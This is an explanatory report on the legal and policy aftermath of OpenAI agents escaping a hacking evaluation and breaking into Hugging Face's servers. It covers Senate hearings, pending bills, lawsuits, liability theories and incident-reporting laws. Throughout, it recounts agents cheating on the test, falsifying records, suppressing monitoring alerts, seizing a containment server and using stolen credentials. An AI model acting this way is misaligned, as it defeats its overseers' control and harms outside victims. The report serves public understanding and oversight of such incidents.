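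He had also wanted more oversight of AI companies long before the July attack gave him something concrete to investigate. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists a bill on evaluating AI risks that he introduced in September 2025, with one Republican and one Democratic cosponsor.

OpenAI gave reporters the same general statement about Hawley's letter as about Van Hollen's. It does not appear to have published answers to the 16 questions.

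### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" on 30 September. Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as the hearing's central example. With Altman absent, senators heard about the attack from people outside OpenAI and could not ask anyone at the company why it had let the tests continue.

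Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the most direct evidence. He summarised the findings published in August and told senators the attack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the test and hide the cheating.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the recent incidents "warning shots". He said AI systems were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them, and recommended independent evaluations throughout development. He also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable by people.

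Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form humans could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said another model might be trained to translate it, but he considered that a brittle solution. The investigators of the July attack had relied on notes that people could read.

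Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less direct human supervision at each step.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, spoke about human attackers who use AI. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system directed the attacker to the network that ran the equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks, and he asked Congress to update the law on sharing information about attacks. The fifth witness, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, spoke mainly about liability.

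Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public. Australia's prime minister had announced the Medicare breach a week before the hearing.

### Would slowing down help China?

The senators disagreed, though not along party lines, about whether stricter rules would let China overtake the United States. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She wanted stronger safeguards but no pause.

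The argument is stronger than a general appeal to national rivalry because Congress can directly control American developers but has much less influence over Chinese ones. If models keep getting better at hacking, a country that stops developing them may have to defend its networks against better models than its own. Restrictions can also drive users to Chinese products, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the attack. The Senate Democrats who wrote to the administration in August warned that unpredictable controls on American models made Chinese ones more appealing.

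Gallego questioned the assumption that China would leave its AI agents unrestrained. He asked why a government that tightly controls the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. An uncontrolled agent threatens whoever runs it, so China has its own reasons for caution. In her December article, Trahan pointed out that California has had a law on advanced AI since January and is still home to many of the leading companies. She concluded that the facts had "debunked" the China argument.

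Supporters of the kill switch bill went further, arguing that control over agents helps developers move faster. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared this control to the brakes on a car, saying that companies that can stop their agents can use them in riskier settings and win more customers. The delay to Astra after the attack gives this argument some support.

None of this fully answers Ernst's objection. China could restrict what agents do in public and still train stronger models as fast as it can. California's law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it has been in force for less than a year, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a pause. But the objection applies only weakly to most of what Congress was considering. Reporting an incident or maintaining a way to shut a model down takes a small part of a large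 company's effort. Independent audits would be a bigger burden, and how much bigger would depend on whether a release had to wait for them.

The objection that the United States would fall behind China is much stronger against the bill from Sanders and Casar. They want the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but their pause would begin without waiting for other countries to join. Anyone who supports the pause has to believe either that China would follow or that the danger justifies falling behind.

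### Where things stood in early December

| Measure | Link to the attack | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Drafted before the attack was public, but sponsors cite it | Introduced, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Grew out of a draft from 4 June | Introduced, not passed; Trahan was revising it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sponsors cite the attack; the call for a pause was older | Announced in September, not passed |
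| Hawley's AI evaluation bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Not passed |
| House Democrats' August letters | Response to the attack and to Anthropic's breaches | Both companies replied; Casar rejected the replies as inadequate |
| Van Hollen's request for access | Cites the attack | General statement from OpenAI |
| Hawley's investigation | Response to the attack and to researchers' warnings | One hearing, no published findings |
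| Annual defence bill | Main AI disputes unrelated to the attack | Still under negotiation |

The defence bill mattered because Congress passes one every year, so lawmakers can use it to carry measures that would struggle to pass alone. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. According to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026), Democrats were still trying on 12 November to remove a provision on weapons technology and Israel.

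The defense bill's AI provisions had little to do with breakouts. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in charge of decisions to use lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The main dispute in November was over AI chip exports. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for leaving new export controls out of the bill to protect the American chip industry. Congress was still considering the controls on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

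Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning both chambers in the November elections. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. They also want to protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, a goal that Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, named among his priorities.

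President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, still thought legislation was much more likely than people expected, because a crisis could build support for it or Democrats could attach it to a must-pass bill. One reason for more caution is that Congress did little after a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards.

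Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Bracy noted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that control of the committees will give Democrats subpoena power. In October, senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools acted in unintended ways. From January, they will be able to demand those answers. Casar has said that AI executives should testify under oath. Altman declined Hawley's invitation, but a subpoena would be much harder to decline.

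## Who is liable when an agent hacks without instructions

Congress has passed no law on AI agents that break into computers, so courts have to judge the July attack under laws written for human hackers. Those laws punish people who knowingly enter a computer without permission. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED pointed out, but not to leave the test or enter another company's servers. No evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or knew about the break-in during the attack.

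### The two computer-access laws

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Section 502 of California's Penal Code applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed, and has separate offences for copying data and planting harmful code. Both laws let victims sue.

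| Element | Federal Act | California's section 502 | The July facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce | Any computer, system or network | Hugging Face's servers fit both |
| Act | Accessing it and obtaining information | Accessing it, or causing access | Agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Permission | None | None | Hugging Face gave none, and the agents used stolen credentials |
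| State of mind | Intentional | Knowing | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the break-in or known of it at the time |
| For a civil suit | Damage or loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year | Damage or loss to the owner or lessee of the computer or data | Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure |

Only the state of mind is seriously in doubt. A hacker can be guilty without choosing each victim. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next and spread much faster than he had planned. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, even though he had not meant to do any damage. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to attack a program on its own machines, which is legal. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*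 points out the same problem, that the federal Act requires intent but no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

Recklessness alone is not enough for liability under the Act. The Act covers people who cause damage recklessly, and some who cause it without fault, but only if they entered the computer intentionally. It also rules out civil suits over the negligent design of software. OpenAI's earlier warnings suggest that it took a serious risk, but not that it intended a break-in.

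The warnings could matter more if a court accepted that OpenAI had been wilfully blind. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff looked into the warnings, misjudged them and fixed too little, which is closer to carelessness than to deliberate avoidance. That assessment would change if an internal message showed that someone had predicted an attack on outsiders and chosen not to check, but the public has not seen OpenAI's internal discussions.

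A plaintiff could argue instead that the agents' own knowledge is enough to make OpenAI liable. Courts ordinarily hold a company responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work, and often treat what those employees know as known to the company. Some of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their authorised target. If a court treated the agents like employees, it could hold OpenAI liable even if the company had no earlier warning. That would be a large step, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and the court would have to accept a model's text as evidence of knowledge in the legal sense. It would also be odd to treat agents as people only when this helps to make their developer liable.

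Britain has a similar difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that Parliament passed the country's computer-misuse law in 1990, long before anyone had such agents in mind, and that the law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can hack.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but little else is publicly known about any criminal inquiry into it. Florida has a criminal investigation involving OpenAI, but ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues* (2026) describes it as an inquiry into whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The state inquiries announced into the July attack have so far relied on civil law.

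### The first lawsuit over the attack

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. CNBC reported that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

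LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing that access, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant". Under the law, a contaminant is code designed to alter, damage or transmit information without the owner's permission. LASST claims both that the agents knowingly entered without permission and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

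Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under Section 502, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks another law, but only if the plaintiff lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

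This may be enough for LASST to sue. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue an insurer on similar grounds, because the association's staff had spent time helping doctors deal with the insurer's policy. The court required that the group's mission be genuine and predate the dispute, and that the time not be spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents is LASST's normal work, so the attack didn't make it use any extra resources.

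LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove knowledge, so OpenAI could defend itself by saying that nobody at the company knew. Defendants can also still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, but OpenAI's earlier warnings would weaken that argument.

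LASST has another claim that may be easier to prove, because it would not have to show that anyone knew about the break-in. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair practices as well as unlawful ones, and LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly makes other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. It points to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. LASST could also rely on OpenAI's decisions to switch off safeguards, set tasks that agents could not solve as intended, and restart the tests after agents had taken over a server.

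LASST wants an injunction instead of damages. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The law already forbids this, but disobeying a court order carries its own penalties. If agents broke out again without anyone noticing, it would still be hard to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. The parts of the request aimed at unfair practices would do more to achieve that than the ban on unauthorised access.

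To get an injunction, LASST has to persuade the court that the conduct is likely to continue. Constantin reports that, to show this, the complaint lists other hacks, including an attack in May on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI can answer that it has since retired the research model and rebuilt its controls.

Hugging Face, which suffered the clearest loss, has not joined the suit. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing, for what he called structural reasons. OpenAI accepts that the attack was serious but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The case seems to be at an early stage, and no ruling had become public by early December.

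### The states

State attorneys general had been pressing OpenAI since the summer. On 3 August Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a letter in which 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The states also told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Three weeks later Alabama, one of the 15, announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. On 28 September Florida, which had been suing OpenAI since June, asked a court to block the company from developing models without independent oversight.

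California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the company and its foundation, also in San Francisco and under the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike LASST, an attorney general can use that law without showing a loss of their own.

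Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safeguards and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. He alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

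The evidence supports foreseeability much more strongly than intent, and the early warnings are central to the argument for foreseeability. The nuisance claim is harder to prove because it depends on danger to critical infrastructure and the public, while the known damage in July fell mostly on one company.

Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and to make it give up profits from the practices he describes and return money that others lost. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer as a violation, but the ordered changes would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

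OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). Anthropic's breakouts partly support this. But other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and Bonta's case concerns how OpenAI responded to its own warnings and to his subpoenas.

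Four days earlier, four advocacy groups, whose lawyers include LASST, had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack but mostly concerns what more powerful models might do. Naming several companies makes the suit harder to dismiss as singling one out, but the groups are also asking a court to decide much more than who was responsible for one break-in.

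### Negligence and strict liability

The Senate hearing on 30 September covered ways to hold a developer liable without proving that anyone meant to hack. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, named state negligence and product-liability claims, along with federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. He told Liu that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law" and that clearer legislation would be better.

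In a negligence case, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused it a loss. The warnings would matter more here than under any other rule, because OpenAI would have to explain why it let the run continue in June and restarted the tests in July. Had there been no warnings, it could plausibly say that it had isolated its agents and that they had escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

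A court could reduce Hugging Face's damages because the company had left credentials for other systems on a server used to prepare datasets. California courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face would probably argue that the agents' changes to its systems counted as property damage.

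Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed before the attack became public, makes product liability claims against OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn. But product liability normally covers products that a company puts on the market, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

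Hawley wanted a simpler rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." Taken literally, this is strict liability. Hugging Face would only have to show that OpenAI's agents had caused its losses. OpenAI would owe the same compensation whether or not it had received a warning, though a court might add punitive damages if it had. One advantage is that a victim would not need to use records that OpenAI controls to work out what its staff knew and when. After months of letters and subpoenas, nobody outside the company yet has a full account of the June decision.

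Ohm urged senators to consider a narrower form of strict liability, covering agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The July attack injured nobody, so Hugging Face could use such a rule only if a model-sharing platform counted as critical infrastructure. Ohm also pointed out that criminal laws based on human intent fit autonomous systems badly.

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In deciding whether an activity qualifies, they consider whether reasonable care could have removed the risk. If OpenAI is right that its new controls would have caught the agents before the break-in, ordinary care could have prevented much of the danger. That would help a negligence claim but weaken the argument for strict liability.

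Neither rule works well when the harm is too large for the responsible company to pay for. The advocacy groups' complaint cites a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so it has no more financial reason to avoid a loss ten times its value than a loss equal to its value. For such cases, governments need rules that apply before the damage happens.

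### Would liability discourage testing or disclosure?

Lawsuits could make AI less safe if they led developers to test less or publish less about what went wrong. These cases give some support to the concern about publishing, because the lawyers would have had much less material if OpenAI had published nothing. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and from the outside investigation that OpenAI had supplied with records. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

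However, developers can also be sued for withholding information. Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly withheld, and says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Lawmakers can also protect developers that disclose what happened without excusing the harm. California already bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that people are not afraid to make them. Congress has given some legal protection to companies that share information about cyberattacks, and it could similarly protect developers that report breakouts promptly.

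The effect on testing depends more on which liability rule applies. Under negligence law, a careful tester should pay for little beyond its precautions, because a test that stays inside its sandbox harms no outsider. Under strict liability, even a careful tester would have to pay for a breakout. That would not necessarily discourage testing if the same rule applied to models on sale, because a developer that skipped testing would risk paying for harm its customers' agents caused later. If Congress made developers pay only for breakouts during tests, releasing a model untested could become cheaper than testing it first.

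## What the law required to be reported, and to whom

After an AI-powered attack, the developer may have to tell the government what its model did, and the victim may have to report that it was attacked. People who argue about reporting such attacks often confuse these two duties. In July 2026, OpenAI was the developer and Hugging Face was the victim, and neither seems to have had a clear legal duty to report the attack to the government.

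### What three states require of developers

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report incidents, so the existing duties come from state laws. Only California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, could have applied to the attack, because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations the next day.

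All three laws cover "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the fines for not reporting apply only to large ones. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very capable model and fail to report an incident without risking a fine.

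The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and *S. 8828*, which sets New York's penalties; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
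| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

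If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Other reports can be very short. California requires only the incident's date, a brief description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

New York nearly copied California's terms. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline that applied only to confirmed incidents, but legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" test, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The test matters because a company that is still investigating can say it has not discovered anything yet. Under New York's wording, the reporting period can begin before the company reaches a conclusion.

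New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It should cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but it might not cover the internal research model that carried out most of the attack, unless OpenAI staff built or used it in New York.

### Was the attack a "critical safety incident"?

Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define in almost identical words. There are four kinds:

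- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or takes them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The laws set the scale of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
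- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the deception.

The attack didn't kill or injure anyone and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but under these laws a loss of control alone is reportable only if someone is hurt.

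Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the deception category in the weeks after OpenAI's admission. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but noted that nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified records that investigators described in August strengthen the case for deception. OpenAI could still reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that a scorer is a performance measure, not a control or a monitor.

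The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also thought this requirement was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception too broadly when it said the law expressly excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

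They considered catastrophic risk the hardest part to prove, because the attack did limited damage and was far from causing mass injury. A reasonable counterargument is that the laws list conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and the agents did both. But the laws don't explain how a small incident can "demonstrate" a greater risk of a very large one. Given the August findings, the attack arguably met the definition, but a company acting in good faith could have decided that it did not.

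### Did OpenAI report it to California?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and the state says it did not have to. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the falsified records.

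OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported. These may have included one in California, but outsiders can't check because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. The first official summary, with anonymised totals, is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

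SB 53 has another reporting channel that fits the research model better. Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES invites developers to submit these summaries confidentially, along with their incident reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if "any" means a company must report only the assessments it has done, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to do fewer assessments or do them badly.

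The law could also apply to the July events even if OpenAI had no duty to report them. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow the framework. If OpenAI broke its own published rules when it let the tests continue in June, it could have violated the law even if nothing that happened was a critical safety incident.

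### When victims have to report

Hugging Face was already subject to some general rules. California, like other states, requires companies to notify people when intruders get certain kinds of personal data, but the technical search data that the agents read at Hugging Face probably doesn't qualify. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about an attack, generally within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule didn't apply to Hugging Face because it is privately owned.

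Congress created a much broader duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The Act requires organisations in critical sectors to report a substantial cyberattack to the cyber-defence agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. But Congress left CISA to define which organisations and attacks the Act covers, and nobody has to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect.

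CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Businesses complained that this was far too many and that the rule would duplicate what they already had to send to other regulators. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and postponed the rule to May 2026. In November the administration's task force was still discussing how to encourage critical industries to report attacks, which suggests that the mandatory system was not yet working.

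The proposed rule might well have covered Hugging Face. Information technology is one of the 16 critical sectors, and the proposal includes most organisations in those sectors that are larger than a small business. Gaining administrator-level access to a cluster and downloading private source code would probably count as a substantial attack. If Hugging Face realised on 13 July what had happened, its deadline would have been 16 July, the day it told the public.

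So the duty would have changed little about how fast Hugging Face acted, but it would have let an agency compare the victim's report with the developer's. Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server among the evidence, and OpenAI already knew that agents had taken over that server. If both companies had reported what they knew to the same agency by 16 July, the agency could have made the connection before OpenAI did on 20 July. It would have needed enough staff to compare reports within days. Under current law, however, developers report to California's emergency office, while victims are supposed to report to CISA.

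The 2022 Act also enforces reporting more gently than the state laws do, because Congress wanted victims to see CISA as a source of help. If CISA suspects that an organisation has failed to report, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena, but it can't simply fine the organisation for being late. Regulators generally may not punish a company based solely on its own report.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

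The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't require anyone to report anything. It removes legal risks that might stop companies from sharing information voluntarily. Companies may exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) explains. These indicators are technical information about a threat, such as the address an attack came from, a sample of malicious code or a description of a security flaw.

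The law protects companies from lawsuits over this sharing and over monitoring their own networks for threats, as long as they follow its rules, such as removing personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. It also exempts the shared information from public-records requests and lets rivals exchange it without violating antitrust law.

Businesses care about the protection for monitoring as much as the protection for sharing. The Express Tribune noted that a security team inspecting traffic on its network is also reading other people's communications, which might break wiretapping or surveillance rules without that protection. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) predicts that without the law, companies' lawyers will gain a veto over what gets shared. That is probably a little too strong, because companies exchanged threat data before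 2015 and could do so again. But they would share it more slowly and selectively, and speed matters a great deal when attackers are using the same flaw against many targets.

Congress originally wrote the law to last ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, as the federal government shut down. In November, as part of the deal that reopened the government, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to the end of September. As of 5 December, the law was due to expire on 11 December, under a further extension Congress made on 2 September.

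Congress has repeatedly given the law short extensions, even though most of industry and many members of both parties want a long renewal. One obstacle in 2025 was Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the responsible committee. He wanted new limits on CISA's involvement with online speech, an issue unrelated to AI agents.

The 2015 law would help companies share only some of the information about a breakout. Hugging Face could rely on it to share the addresses and code that the agents had used, and OpenAI could rely on it to tell others about the flaws in Artifactory. It fits a developer's account of its own model much less well, because an explanation of why an agent ignored its instructions, or of how training might have encouraged this, is not obviously a threat indicator. The law also protects only the act of sharing, not what the company did beforehand. OpenAI could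 not have escaped a lawsuit over the break-in by sending the details to CISA, and a bank that reports an attack can still face claims that its security was poor.

### Three starting points and two deadlines

If a 15-day rule and a 72-hour rule had both been in force throughout the summer, with the definition that the three states use, the deadlines would have depended on which event started the reporting period.

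| Event | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline | Did it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: OpenAI staff see agents reaching the internet | 29 May | 10 June | Almost certainly not |
| 5 July: Responders find an unauthorised administrator account | 8 July | 20 July | Probably not |
| 20 July: OpenAI identifies the agents as its own | 23 July | 4 August | Arguably, but California said no |

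Nobody was hurt in May, there is little sign that the agents were deceiving OpenAI, and it would have been hard to argue at the time that their behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would therefore have had nothing to report, whatever the deadline.

The case that the events of 5 July had to be reported is somewhat stronger. Agents had secretly given themselves control of a server that was part of the barrier around them, which looks more like subverting a control. OpenAI might still have argued that the agents had used a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The "reasonable belief" test in New York and Illinois wouldn't have settled the matter, because it helps when a company is unsure what happened, and the doubt here is whether the events were serious enough to count.

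The strongest of the three cases is 20 July. But the evidence of deception may have become clear only later, as staff and outsiders went through the records, and the reporting period might then have started in August.

If each event had been reportable, the shorter deadline would have made every report due 12 days earlier, and counting from 26 May instead of 20 July would have made it due 55 days earlier. Under either deadline, a report on the May events would have reached the government at least a month before the break-in, and a report on the events of 20 July would have arrived after OpenAI had told the public.

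The length of the deadline could have made a difference on 5 July. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face, and a 15-day deadline nine days after they did. For the security alert on 27 June, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, one day after the break-in. Legislators in New York and Illinois were therefore right to shorten the deadline, but a shorter deadline won't get the early events reported as long as the definition excludes them all.

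It is also unclear what an early report would have achieved. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test, and in a report on 8 July OpenAI would probably have said that it had found and fixed the problem, as it believed it had. Reporting might have been more useful inside OpenAI, because to write even a short report in May, somebody would have had to find out what the agents were doing and tell senior staff. The leaders of the July response might then have known about the message board.

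### Would a wider definition have caught the warnings?

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model, whether or not deception was involved. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He is probably right, but the bill applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so it might not have covered the May events.

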